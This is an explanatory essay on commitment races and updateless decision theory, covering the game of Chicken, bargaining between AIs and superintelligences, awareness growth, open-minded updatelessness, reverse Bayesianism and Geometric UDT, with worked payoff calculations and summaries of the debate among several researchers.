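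Both drivers calculated correctly from a mistaken prior. If nine drivers in ten do swerve, a driver who dares will do slightly better on average than one who doesn't. But each was facing a driver with the same beliefs and the same way of using them. A little more thought about the other driver might have revealed this. Such thought can also reveal that the other driver has already committed, so an agent that would give way on learning this has a reason to avoid thinking about the other driver.

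This is how an early commitment locks in a bad policy. A driver who could still update would swerve on learning that the other was certain to dare, and would get 1 instead of −6, but a driver who has thrown away the steering wheel can't swerve. An updateless driver could turn the wheel, but it still judges policies by a prior that gave the other driver a 90% chance of swerving, and by that prior it has no reason to call the policy a mistake.

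The agent could instead commit to dare unless it learns that the other is already bound to dare, in which case it would swerve. By the same prior, this policy is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, compared with 2.1 for daring without exception. But a rival who foresees the exception can exploit it by binding itself to dare. If a fraction *e* of the rivals who would otherwise have swerved do this, the agent's payoff against them falls from 3 to 1, and the policy is worth 2.8 − 1.8*e*. Once *e* exceeds about 39%, the agent does better by its prior to commit without the exception. An updateless agent may therefore commit to dare even against a rival it learns is bound to dare, knowing that this could cause a crash.

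### Racing without a clock

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) that "consequentialists" will be drawn into such races. He uses the term narrowly, for agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about, for instance whether someone arranged them out of malice. He describes these agents as both bullies and cowards, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and will give in to credible threats themselves.

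Reputation usually limits how much an agent can gain by committing first. Even a consequentialist will refuse to give in to a threat if giving in would invite more threats. But when the stakes are very high, or nobody else is watching, the agent that commits before its rivals can largely control what they do.

"Before" here refers to the order in which an agent learns things, not to the date. Each agent learns about the other at its own pace, and at any point it gives way only to the commitments it has learned of by then. Suppose one agent binds itself in 2100 and another in 2200. If the later agent bound itself before thinking about the earlier one, neither will give way to the other, and they can still crash when they meet in 2300.

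The agents don't have to meet, either. Some writers on decision theory think that agents who can't communicate might still bargain, each by reasoning about what the other would do, which they call *acausal* trade. Kokotajlo thinks the race would be worst in such trade, because others may be working out an agent's thoughts and acting on the result. The agent then can't bluff, and it is under constant pressure to commit before it thinks any further. An agent that can't foresee every consequence of its beliefs has to decide how long to study game theory, or what other agents' programs would output, before it commits.

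His main example involves two AIs that want to avoid being bullied. Each thinks about game theory for a while, then rewrites itself to severely punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. One defines fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. They go to war when they meet years later.

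This could easily happen. Suppose B can have 10 units as long as A takes no more than 5, and B loses two units for each further unit A takes, until A has 10 and B has nothing. If they don't agree, both get nothing. The Nash solution gives A 5 units and B 10, since 5 × 10 is the largest product available. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 6.67, because the most either could get is 10. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, A sees B's demand for 10 as bullying and B sees A's demand for 6.67 the same way, even though both standards are respectable and both AIs adopted theirs for defence.

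Kokotajlo considers the objection that a clever AI would see such an outcome coming, and answers that the AI would weigh the value of thinking longer against that of committing sooner. The race would push it to commit sooner than is best for everyone, so it might be less wise when it commits than its critics are now. Some also object that ruinous threats are fairly rare among people, and he replies that people can hardly bind themselves at all, whereas an AI can alter its own code. He isn't certain the problem is big, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on it.

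In *The Commitment Races problem* he also recalls that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and that he is now glad he "couldn't actually commit to anything then". When readers asked what would have gone wrong, he said that every version he knew of would probably have led to some disastrous behaviour, but admitted that he had no clear example, only a nervous feeling. That is weak evidence that the policy would have been bad, but it shows how quickly someone can become confident enough to bind himself to a theory he has just learned, and then lose that confidence.

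One reader questioned whether an agent needs to hurry to commit. As she understood UDT, an agent that meets a blackmailer can ask what it would have committed to had it foreseen the situation with its present intelligence, and then do that. It gets the benefit of an early commitment while doing its thinking late. Kokotajlo replied that the result depends on what one removes from the agent's mind to construct the hypothetical earlier self. An earlier self that keeps too much of what the agent now knows, including that people are likely to threaten it, will commit to giving in, while one that keeps too little will make commitments that look stupid afterwards. An agent that delays the calculation therefore still has to choose what knowledge to base it on.

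### Whether capable agents would race at all

Yudkowsky thinks that only agents who respond foolishly to an apparently committed rival get caught in these races. He bases this partly on a view he put to Soto, that an updateless agent responds to each new fact as its past self would have wanted. On this view, learning that a rival has committed can't hurt the agent, because it doesn't have to give way. The one exception he allows is a perverse agent that punishes others for having learned something, at a loss to itself.

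He illustrates a better response with the ultimatum game, in which two players receive $10 only if they agree how to divide it. Suppose he thinks $5 each is fair, and a rival demands $6. He agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the rival gets slightly less than $5 on average and would have done better to ask for $5. He would agree to a demand for $9 with a probability just under 5/9. His response doesn't depend on how early the rival committed to its demand.

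The same idea works in Chicken. An agent can swerve by default but dare back with probability *q* if its rival has committed to daring. The rival then expects 3 − 9*q* from committing. If *q* is above 1/9, this is less than the 2 it would get if both swerved. Two agents who follow this policy and can foresee each other therefore have no reason to commit to daring, so both swerve and get 2, and neither has to carry out the threat. With *q* just above 1/9, an agent that did have to carry it out would expect about 0.22, instead of the 1 it would get by swerving.

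That is a real answer to the claim that whoever commits first must win. It also fits Yudkowsky's reasons for working on decision theory. He doubted that two perfectly rational agents, each knowing the other to be rational, would have to betray each other in a one-off *prisoner's dilemma*, where each gains by betraying but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. He suggests approaching commitment races with the same suspicion.

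However, the deterrent depends on the rival's foresight. Suppose a rival has to commit before it can tell whom it will face, and a fraction *p* of agents give way. Even if all the others dare back, committing to dare is worth 3*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 9*p* − 6, which exceeds 2 when *p* is above 8/9. A rival that puts *p* at 90% expects 2.1 and commits. No one can deter it, because it commits before learning anything about the agents who would punish it.

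This also makes Yudkowsky's exception for perverse agents less comforting. One of his critics pointed out that an agent may carry out a threat that gains it nothing because it earlier made a commitment that looked profitable. Such an agent needn't be obviously stupid, since it may have followed the same argument about losing bargaining power as everyone else and committed not to be fair.

Wei Dai wasn't convinced that a good solution exists even in theory. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009, and he didn't know how to turn what Yudkowsky would do in one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to resolve, and said he had been describing properties that a solution would need.

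### Soto's answer

Soto answers that learning trades off against coordinating, and that an agent can choose badly when it decides in advance which facts to act on. In the game of Chicken, an agent that responds to its rival's commitment avoids crashing but gives the rival a reason to commit. An agent that ignores the commitment keeps its bargaining power but may crash. Which policy is better depends on what the agent believes about its rivals before it has studied them.

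Soto makes a similar point about fairness. Yudkowsky's rule gives the other side an incentive to accept his idea of a fair split. But the other side could have a rule that punishes people more the further their idea of fairness is from its own, which would give Yudkowsky an incentive to change his. Yudkowsky denied that sufficiently smart agents would play a game in which whoever reasons at the higher level wins. If someone did play that way, he would refuse every offer below $9, and "Sucks to be them!" Soto answered that the one who refuses is also worse off, because it loses the $1 it could have had.

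Disagreements about fairness needn't lead to war, though. If a rival sincerely thinks it deserves $6 of the $10 and Yudkowsky accepts with probability 5/6, they lose a sixth of the money on average, leaving the rival with $5 and Yudkowsky with about $3.33. This is wasteful, but much better than the outcome for Kokotajlo's two AIs, which committed to punishing severely instead of just enough to remove the gain from demanding more. So the damage depends on what agents commit to as well as when they commit.

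Superintelligent agents might not work all this out. Soto distinguishes tasks of fixed difficulty from tasks that get harder as the agent improves. A better Go player finds it easier to beat a human, but no easier to beat a copy of itself. He thinks reaching an agreement that wastes nothing is more like playing the copy, because smarter agents can find more reliable ways to cooperate but also cleverer ways to get a bit more for themselves. The analogy doesn't show which effect is larger, and he admits that the ability to cooperate might grow faster.

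He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that most superintelligences will settle on the same high, clearly specified level of updatelessness. He gives the same figure for all of them being able to trade from roughly the same position of ignorance, and for their coordinating easily without falling into commitment races. These are personal estimates, not based on a model. He later said that coordination between agents that actually interact might be among the likelier items on his list, and that he thinks nearly all deliberation is probably safe. He worries about the early stages, when an AI might notice that it could be in a race while its beliefs about other agents are still arbitrary.

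Kokotajlo has a similar worry. He agreed with Yudkowsky that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle these situations well, but he isn't confident that the AIs people build will do so in time. Experts asked for a theory of rationality today will usually give one under which agents simply make the best reply to others. An AI could start out with such a theory and bind itself before it was wise enough to adopt a better one. He and Yudkowsky could then both be right, since how mature superintelligences would bargain is only weak evidence of what they might have committed to earlier.

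### An easy solution, and its author's doubts

A post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) would be under no real pressure to commit quickly. An agent can take as long as it likes, provided it finishes its commitment before it reads the other side's by simulating it, and doesn't use so much computing power on its decision that no one else can simulate it. A rival too simple to negotiate with, like a rock with an ultimatum attached, would have no power unless someone more intelligent had made it, and the agent could then bargain with the maker.

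The post replaces the all-or-nothing choice in Chicken with a pie. Each side commits to a share without looking at what the other has chosen. If both ask for 49%, everyone is happy. If both ask for 51%, each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, and then another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Let *x* be the share each ends up with. Then

*x* = 49 − 0.5(51 − *x*),

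so *x* is 47. An overlap of two points costs the two sides six points of the pie between them.

The further punishment deters a side from asking for 70% in the hope of meeting someone who wants only 30%. Without it, a side would lose nothing by asking for too much, because even against a firm side it would still get the most that side was willing to leave it. But the punishment also makes larger misjudgements damaging. If both sides ask for 50 + *k* per cent and follow the corresponding rule, each ends up with 50 − 3*k*. Two sides that ask for 60% get 20% each, and two that ask for two thirds get nothing. The author expects superintelligent agents to guess each other's demands closely enough to avoid this, but Soto doubts that they will.

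The post's author soon had doubts too. By 13 April he gave the solution a 75% chance of working, because each side would have to settle on a commitment without accidentally imagining the other accurately enough to be open to its threats. By 16 April he had found what he called a potentially fatal flaw. A side could add an exception to its commitment, saying that it will give in to a rival that turned itself into a rock with an ultimatum, provided the rival did so before realizing that anyone would make this exception. In Chicken, the exception raises that side's payoff from −6 to 1. It also gives no encouragement to rivals who foresee it, because it doesn't cover them. So there seems to be no reason to leave it out, and once agents include it, rivals that turn themselves into rocks without thinking will win.

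A commenter replied that refusing a rock's ultimatum punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. If agents commonly disguised themselves as rocks, others would learn to refuse all rocks. The author thought this might be a better account than his own, but it works only if the agent that became a rock was influenced by refusals it was too simple to predict in detail. He still thinks his scheme might keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster, a much weaker claim than the one in the title.

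### Ways to slow the race

A driver who wears a blindfold removes the other driver's reward for committing early, because throwing out the steering wheel gains nothing if the first driver can't see it. But the blindfolded driver still has to act on its prior, and it will dare if it thinks the other is more than 7/8 likely to swerve. Wearing a blindfold is also a kind of commitment to act on one's prior. It works best if the other driver knows about it early, so drivers can race to put one on.

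Conditional commitments let an agent leave more of its thinking until later. An agent might commit to first agreeing with any agent it meets on a description of the world, and then dividing the gains by some accepted method. This lets it use whatever it has learned by then. It still has to choose in advance which methods it will accept, and the agents in the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky example would choose differently. It may also need a long time to think of all the right exceptions. During that time, it may discover a rival that will threaten it whatever it does, and add an exception for that rival.

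A more concrete proposal, nicknamed Boomerang, makes each commitment final only after a fixed delay, say one minute, during which its maker can cancel it. Agents publish their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records the times. Each agent submits its final decision in a scrambled form that nobody can read until the delay is over. An agent may make its decision depend on another agent's only if the other commitment becomes final earlier.

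Suppose that one second after the start, Alice publishes a commitment to dare. Bob hasn't seen it, and publishes the same commitment a second later. Both would get −6 without the delay, but it gives Bob time to notice the clash and submit a decision to cancel his commitment if Alice doesn't cancel hers. Alice keeps her commitment and gets 3, while Bob swerves and gets 1. An optional rule also lets Alice's decision depend on a later offer from Bob, so they can still switch to an outcome they both prefer if one of them thinks of it.

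The delay prevents this crash, but it doesn't remove the race. Alice got 3 because she published a second earlier, so both have a reason to publish before thinking. The proposal allows one race at the start and is meant to keep everything after it calm. Bob can also start another race by letting it be known that he will dare no matter what Alice does. If Alice assigns probability *r* to this, keeping her commitment is worth 3 − 9*r* and cancelling it is worth 1, so she backs down once *r* exceeds 2/9, or about 22%. An agent can therefore gain from acquiring a reputation for ruthlessness early, even if others find it only somewhat convincing.

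Agents can avoid the delay by committing somewhere else. The author considers this the hardest part, and hopes that people would use the shared system because everyone else did. An agent could also announce its decision and pay a reliable go-between to scramble it, submit it, and keep the random text used in the scrambling secret. Only the go-between could then prove what the decision was and cancel it, so the announcement would be credible before the minute was up. Someone discussing the protocol mentioned that Bob might also be verifiably updateless when Alice isn't. If his policy is to dare whoever published first, Alice can foresee this and will cancel. Agents would then be back to racing to become updateless first, which no shared system records. Agents that know each other only by thinking about each other couldn't use such a system at all.

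A participant in an early discussion remarked that an agent's decision to think less might be correlated with its opponents' decisions to do the same. Suppose an agent believes that, whichever act it chooses, the other will choose the same one with probability *c*. Daring is then worth 3 − 9*c* and swerving is worth 1 + *c*, so it should swerve if *c* is above 20%. Agents that know they reason alike could therefore slow down together without an institution. An agent that believes it is unusual will keep racing, though. Dai also thought that using such correlations to decide how long an AI should think would be "really hairy".

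Kokotajlo suggests controlling the order in which an AI thinks about things. The AI could keep learning but wait to think in detail about what other agents are likely to commit to until it has found a bargaining method with good properties. Soto thinks people could stop a young AI from making a naive commitment by teaching it things they are already fairly sure are safe, such as *safe Pareto improvements* (changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off). The AI would lose little by waiting if it could avoid thinking about its rivals. But the plan would not slow a rival that has already bound itself to dare, and an AI studying how to bargain will find it hard not to think about whom it might bargain with.

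## Leaving commitments open to revision

An AI that puts off thinking about its rivals still has to commit eventually, and its prior may then leave out something important. A driver in the game of Chicken might commit to daring without having imagined that a rival could dare regardless of what she does. When someone conceives of a possibility they had never considered, philosophers and economists call it *awareness growth*. An agent's designer has to decide whether the agent should keep its commitments after awareness growth.

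### Possibilities missing from the prior

Ordinary updating gives no answer, because it only moves probability among possibilities the agent already has in mind. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, gives the example of a friend, Jan. You think she is a liberal with probability 3/12, a centrist with probability 2/12 and a conservative with probability 7/12. If you learn she isn't a conservative, you scale up the other two probabilities until they add up to 1, which gives 3/5 and 2/5. Suppose instead that you learn nothing about Jan but acquire the concept of a leftist. Your three probabilities already add up to 1, so you have to lower at least one of them to give any probability to her being a leftist. Updating doesn't tell you which to lower or by how much.

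Suppose a driver, Alice, is certain that her rival is a normal predictor, one who foresees her policy and makes the best reply to it. She commits to daring and expects him to swerve, but he dares. To update on this event, E, she would replace the probability of each hypothesis X with P(X and E)/P(E). She gave E a probability of zero, so she would have to divide by zero. If she had allowed for an occasional slip, P(E) would have been small but positive. All her probability would still have stayed on normal predictors, because conditioning cannot raise a hypothesis's probability from zero.

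Awareness can grow by splitting an old possibility or by adding a new one. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, imagine someone wondering what is on at the cinema. She has considered two languages, French and German, and two genres, thriller and comedy, which makes four combinations. If she realizes the language might be easy or difficult, each combination splits in two (*refinement*). If she realizes the film might be a drama, she gains two new combinations (*expansion*).

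Alice might have prepared for this by reserving some probability for "something I haven't thought of". A commenter on her game argued along these lines that she needs only a sensible estimate of how many rivals won't back down, and no special rule for changing her mind. The reserve might make her more cautious, but she can't work out what daring is worth against rivals she can't describe. Once she thinks of a particular kind of rival, she also has to decide how much of the reserve it deserves and whether the reserve was large enough. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues more optimistically that orthodox Bayesianism is well suited to awareness growth if one accepts her "refinement view". On a view of this kind, the reckless rival was part of some vaguer possibility all along. But Alice would still have to decide whether to judge her commitment by the vague possibility or by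 the detailed ones that have replaced it.

### Closed-minded and open-minded agents

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) defines several ways of being updateless when an agent can become aware of new possibilities. A *closed-minded* agent ignores them and carries on with its plan. It is dynamically consistent, but it can't correct a plan it made in ignorance. Sometimes it can't carry out the plan, for instance if it discovers a rule of the game that forbids its next move. It would then need some further instruction, such as to follow the nearest policy the rules allow.

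An *open-minded* agent revises its prior to the one it now thinks it should have had when it first became updateless, had it been aware of everything it is aware of now. It doesn't condition this prior on what it has since observed. It then follows the policy it should have adopted at the start, judged by this prior, but chooses only among policies that fit what it has already done. A driver who has thrown her steering wheel out of the window can't get it back by becoming open-minded. The paper calls this agent *ex-ante optimal* because its policy is best as judged from the starting point.

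In the comments, a reader noted that this resembles Meacham's cohesive decision theory, in which an agent follows the strategy that looks best by its initial probabilities. A co-author agreed and suggested reading those probabilities as the ones the agent would or should have had if it had been more aware. Meacham's agent would then change its strategy as its awareness grew, even though it would still judge strategies from its initial standpoint.

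Alice's game shows how the proposal works. Her rival moves first, and she sees his move before making her own. If he swerves, she dares and gets 3. If he dares, she can *hold firm* by daring as well, or *yield* by swerving. A normal predictor swerves if he foresees that she will hold firm, and dares if he foresees that she will yield. Now let *q* be the prior probability that her rival is of another kind, which always dares. Holding firm is worth

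3(1 − *q*) − 6*q* = 3 − 9*q*,

and yielding is worth 1 against either kind of rival. Alice should therefore yield if *q* is above 2/9. (Macé and colleagues use different payoffs, with −10 for a crash, −1 for yielding and 0 for winning, which puts the threshold at 1/10.)

Suppose Alice goes updateless before she has thought of the second kind of rival. As far as she knows, *q* is zero, so she commits to holding firm and expects to get 3. Then she sees her rival dare, and it occurs to her that some people always do. If she decides that *q* should have been 0.5 from the start, holding firm was worth −1.5. A closed-minded Alice keeps her commitment and crashes, while an open-minded Alice revises it, yields and gets 1.

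Becoming open-minded differs from updating on the dare because it corrects Alice's prior for what she had failed to imagine, but not for what she has seen. Suppose she decides instead that *q* should have been 0.1. Holding firm is then worth 2.1, so she still holds firm, even though she can now infer that her rival always dares. A normal predictor would have foreseen her policy and swerved. An updateful Alice would yield here, but the open-minded one crashes and gets −6.

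The commenter who favoured a sensible initial estimate thought that bringing in irrational opponents changed the game. Macé and colleagues answer that a rival who always dares could be perfectly rational. He might prefer a crash to backing down, or he might have committed himself to a principle of fairness that Alice has never heard of.

### What rivals gain by making an agent aware

Open-mindedness hurts Alice if her rival turns out to be a normal predictor. He can foresee that if he dares, Alice will think of reckless drivers, decide that *q* should have been 0.5, and yield. So he dares. He gets 3 instead of the 1 he would have got by swerving, and Alice gets 1 instead of 3.

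Macé and colleagues call an agent *exploitable* if two conditions hold for some kind of adversary. The adversary's best policy makes the agent aware of something new, and the policy the agent then considers best does worse against that adversary, by the agent's revised beliefs, than its old policy would have done. Alice meets this definition whenever her revised *q* is above 2/9.

A closed-minded agent can't be exploited in this way, so the authors also define an *unexploitable* open-minded agent. It revises its policy when its awareness grows, unless doing so would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps to a policy that was acceptable before. These are the four agents' responses when they see the rival dare and the possibility of a reckless one occurs to them:

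| Agent | If *q* should have been 0.1 | If *q* should have been 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed-minded | Holds firm | Holds firm |
| Ex-ante-optimal open-minded | Holds firm | Yields |
| Unexploitable open-minded | Holds firm | Holds firm |
| Updateful | Yields | Yields |

At a *q* of 0.5, Alice can only hold firm or yield. Holding firm makes her unexploitable but is worth −1.5 by her revised prior, while yielding is worth 1 but lets a normal predictor exploit her. She therefore can't be both ex-ante optimal and unexploitable. The paper concludes that agents can't always have both properties, and it favors ex-ante optimality because an agent who accepts its revised prior has already counted the losses from exploitation when working out which policy is best. By yielding, Alice loses 2 when a normal predictor exploits her, but she avoids losing 7 when her rival is one who always dares.

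The conflict is milder if Alice can randomize and the predictor can foresee only the odds. Suppose she responds to a dare by daring back 23% of the time. A normal predictor who dares then expects 0.77 × 3 − 0.23 × 6 = 0.93, so he prefers to swerve and get 1, and Alice gets 3. Against a rival who always dares, she expects 0.77 × 1 − 0.23 × 6 = −0.61. With *q* at 0.5, this policy is worth about 1.2, which is better than yielding, and no normal predictor gains by making her aware. But once *q* is above about 0.56, no such mixture is as good as yielding outright, and the conflict returns. The result therefore still holds in general, but an agent that can randomize will face the conflict less often.

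Kokotajlo objected that open-mindedness restarts the commitment race. A rival that behaves in some crazy, unexpected way can get other agents to include such behaviour in their priors, perhaps with a substantial probability. The best commitment under the new prior may be to give in. Agents who foresee this will hurry to commit to outlandish threats.

One of the authors replied that Alice is no worse off than if she had known about every kind of rival from the beginning, because she would have wanted to yield then too, and normal predictors would have exploited this. Kokotajlo objected that someone who gives in to threats, and attracts terrible ones as a result, could use the same defence. The author answered that revising a prior differs from updating on evidence, because the only incentive it gives others is to make an agent aware of things it would have wanted to be aware of anyway.

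That answer works if a rival makes Alice aware of everything relevant, but a rival can choose what to bring to her attention. Suppose there are also bluffers, who seem to dare but swerve at the last moment, so that holding firm against them is worth 3 and yielding to them is worth 1. With all three kinds in mind, Alice might give a prior of 0.2 to normal predictors, 0.2 to rivals who always dare and 0.6 to bluffers. Holding firm is then worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so she should hold firm. But if she never thinks of bluffers and gives the other two kinds equal probability, she yields. A predictor who dares in order to remind her of rivals who always dare has no reason to mention bluffers. Open-minded agents therefore need a way to keep looking for possibilities that nobody has pointed out to them, and that takes time.

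Kokotajlo conceded that a revised prior is probably harder to manipulate than ordinary beliefs. If Alice has already thought of reckless drivers, seeing one doesn't change her prior, so the trick works only once. He thought this would plausibly reduce the problem somewhat, but wanted someone to spell out by how much.

### Where the revised prior comes from

Alice's decision depends on whether she sets *q* above or below 2/9, and Macé and colleagues assume she has a method for setting it. They mention one method, which they call unrealistic, of treating the known kinds of rival as equally likely, so that *q* is one half. The result depends on how one divides the possibilities, as with the colours of MBlume's marble. If Alice had already distinguished four kinds of normal predictor, *q* would be one fifth and she would hold firm. They suggest that a more realistic Alice would consider the evolutionary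 processes that shape how rivals reason, and how often these would produce one who always dares.

A popular proposal for limiting how much a prior may change is *reverse Bayesianism*. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø gave it its name, and several philosophers have defended versions of it. Let P be someone's probabilities before her awareness grows and P⁺ her probabilities afterwards. For any two incompatible possibilities A and B that she already had in mind, and to which she gave some probability, reverse Bayesianism requires that

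P⁺(A)/P⁺(B) = P(A)/P(B).

If the filmgoer thought German twice as likely as French, she should still think so after realizing that the film might be a drama. In Jan's case, the rule keeps the probabilities of liberal, centrist and conservative in the ratio 3 : 2 : 7. If the new possibility, that she is a leftist, gets a probability of 0.2, the other three become 0.2, 0.13 and 0.47. The rule doesn't determine the new possibility's probability, so Alice couldn't use it to set *q*. It would only fix the proportions among the kinds of rival she already knew.

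Reverse Bayesianism fails even as a rule about proportions. Steele and Stefánsson describe seeing your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't crossed your mind. An affair now seems less likely relative to their simply being good friends, and it isn't irrational to think so. The new possibility changes how likely the old ones are relative to each other, which reverse Bayesianism doesn't allow.

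A defender can say that this happens in two steps. First you become aware of the party and keep the old proportions, and then you learn something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing prompts the second step, so it would be a spontaneous change of mind that is hard to justify. They consider a weaker rule, which keeps the proportion between two possibilities only when the new one doesn't favour either over the other.

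Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, shows that this doesn't work either. In one of her cases, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You assign a probability of 0.5 to the landlord and 0.5 to Bob, the only tenant you have thought of. Then you realize there might be another tenant. You had given "Bob" and "a tenant" the same probability, so unrestricted reverse Bayesianism requires you to keep them equal, which leaves no probability for the other tenant. The weaker rule lets you assign 0.4 to the landlord, 0.4 to Bob and 0.2 to the other tenant, which seems reasonable.

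Suppose you are about to see the toss of a fair coin that you think has a lion on its tails side. You assign probability 0.5 to both heads and the lion. You then learn that some coins of this type show Stonehenge instead. The weaker rule requires you to keep heads and the lion equal, so giving Stonehenge some probability means lowering both, say to 0.4. This is absurd, because the design on one side has no effect on how the coin lands. An updateless agent that made this mistake would value a policy of paying in counterfactual mugging at $3,940 instead of $4,950. Since the coin and shower cases have the same logical structure but require different answers, Mahtani argues that no formal restriction will fix the rule.

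Mahtani's own explanation is that people often have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. Suppose you hear that Bob's home has another tenant. You will hardly be surprised if he lives in what looks like communal accommodation, but you will be astonished if you have often stayed in his cosy flat and nobody has mentioned one. Something about your earlier state of mind must explain the difference. An open-minded agent could similarly ask how surprised it would have been at the start to meet a reckless driver, and set *q* accordingly. This helps less with possibilities that depend on radically new concepts, which she leaves aside, and an AI might well need such concepts to understand other AIs.

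Reverse Bayesianism is still disputed. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, answers Mahtani by separating the revision of what one is aware of from the extension of one's beliefs to cover it. He argues that one needs a theory of the revision before one can state a rule such as reverse Bayesianism. Pettigrew rejects two versions of the rule, then takes six arguments for ordinary updating and works out what they imply about awareness growth. All six support the same rule for responding to evidence, but they support three different rules for awareness growth. One allows any new probabilities, another sets fairly modest limits, and the third is implausibly strict. He concludes that rationality constrains people's response to awareness growth much less than their response to evidence. If he is right, when two reasonable open-minded agents first think of the same kind of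 rival, one could yield and the other crash.

### What open-minded updatelessness leaves out

The proposal is least developed for mathematical facts. An agent may first understand a mathematical statement at the same moment it finds a proof. To be open-minded about the statement, the agent has to ask what probability it should have given it before having the proof, and nobody has a good general account of such probabilities. Kokotajlo thought the original problem would return here, because an agent that ignores its observations still builds up its hypotheses by thinking, and it can race other agents while it does so. Like Soto, he doubted that there is a clean line between mathematical and empirical facts. The author who replied to him agreed that mathematical facts are a difficulty, but thought every decision theory that needs probabilities for them shares it.

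An agent may also discover better principles for setting priors. Suppose Alice has always treated every kind of rival as equally likely, and later concludes that she should have gone by how common each kind is. She hasn't thought of a new kind of rival, but her old prior now looks arbitrary to her. Macé, Clifton and Kollin wanted agents to be able to revise commitments in such cases. One of them confirmed this in a comment under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, describing the idea as revising the prior through new possibilities or through "philosophy". They didn't work out how this would go. An agent that may revise its principles needs some way to tell a better principle from one that merely suits its present circumstances. For example, adopting the principle "give no weight to the heads world" would save it $100 whenever Omega asked for money.

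They also asked, but did not answer, whether an agent should be open-minded about its values. Alice might come to think that crashing is far worse than she had believed, or that her rival's welfare matters too. If she can revise her policy on these grounds, her rivals gain another way to manipulate her, but if she can't, she may have to carry out a plan she now finds abhorrent. One reader thought the unanswered questions about priors and logic should have come first, because so much depends on them. That seems a fair warning against building an agent on the proposal as it stands. But the closed-minded agent also needs a prior and probabilities for mathematical facts, and it has no way to correct them.

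### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski has tried to give open-minded updatelessness a more definite form. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, his 2024 dialogue about choosing a prior, he reported a suggestion by Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor that an agent could treat its hypotheses as parties to a negotiation, instead of simply adding up their expected values. He illustrated it with an agent that has $500 and expects Omega to ask for $100 five times, always on the strength of the same coin toss. The agent chooses how often to pay by multiplying its final wealth if the coin lands heads by its final wealth if it lands tails:

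| Times it pays | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

It pays twice and then stops, whereas an agent that maximized expected value would pay all five times. But this answer depends on measuring each side's gains from a baseline of $0. If the baseline is instead the $500 that the agent could keep, any payment leaves it worse off on tails, so it never pays.

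*Geometric UDT* (2025) turns the suggestion into a rule. The designer divides the prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on, and takes as a fallback the policy β that an updateful agent would follow. The agent then looks for the policy π that maximizes the product of the gains over that fallback,

∏_i (E[U | H_i, π] − E[U | H_i, β]).

This is the Nash bargaining solution, with the hypotheses in place of the bargainers. As a commenter pointed out, two losses multiply to a positive number, so one has to exclude any policy that does worse than the fallback under even one hypothesis. The agent then does at least as well as an updateful agent would, whichever hypothesis is true.

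In Demski's motivating case, which has "nosy" puppy and rainbow hypotheses, a standard UDT agent makes rainbows even after learning that people want puppies. Under Geometric UDT, the fallback is to make whatever people turn out to want, which is worth 90 if they want puppies and 100 if they want rainbows. Making rainbows everywhere is worth 200 if people want rainbows but nothing if they want puppies, so the rule excludes it. No other policy improves on the fallback under both hypotheses either, so the AI gives people what they want.

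Demski describes this as replacing the agent's honest prior with a "fair" one. In the example, the honest prior gives puppies a probability of 50%, which makes rainbows everywhere the best policy. The fallback is among the best policies only if that probability is 100/190, or about 53%, because making puppies and making rainbows are then equally good. The agent acts as if it had the fair prior, so it still counts as updateless, but it got the number by bargaining rather than by estimating how likely the hypothesis was.

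A commenter thought that the standard agent had been right to make rainbows, if people care about all possible worlds equally and rainbows are easier to make. Demski answered that Geometric UDT is better by people's true values, whatever those are. That is true compared with the updateful fallback, which Geometric UDT can never do worse than, but not compared with making rainbows everywhere, since people who in fact value rainbows would get 200 from that and only 100 from Geometric UDT. Geometric UDT does avoid a disaster for people who value puppies, but this is a reason to accept a lower expected value only if one cares more about avoiding disasters than expected value under the honest prior would justify.

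How the rule handles Omega's offer depends on how the designer divides the prior. Suppose heads and tails are separate hypotheses. In a single counterfactual mugging, the fallback is to refuse, which is worth nothing under either hypothesis. Paying gains $10,000 under heads but loses $100 under tails, so the rule excludes it. As Demski put it earlier, the side that pays "simply loses out", and the side that benefits has nothing to offer in return.

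Suppose Omega also runs a second mugging on the same toss with the roles of heads and tails reversed, asking for $100 on heads and paying $10,000 on tails.

| Policy | Gain under heads | Gain under tails | Allowed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 | Yes |
| Pay only when asked on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | No |
| Pay only when asked on heads | −$100 | $10,000 | No |
| Pay in both | $9,900 | $9,900 | Yes |

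The agent pays in both and is $9,900 better off however the coin lands. The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs. Geometric UDT therefore gives a formal basis for paying in that dilemma but refusing in Nesov's problem, a combination critics had called a fudge.

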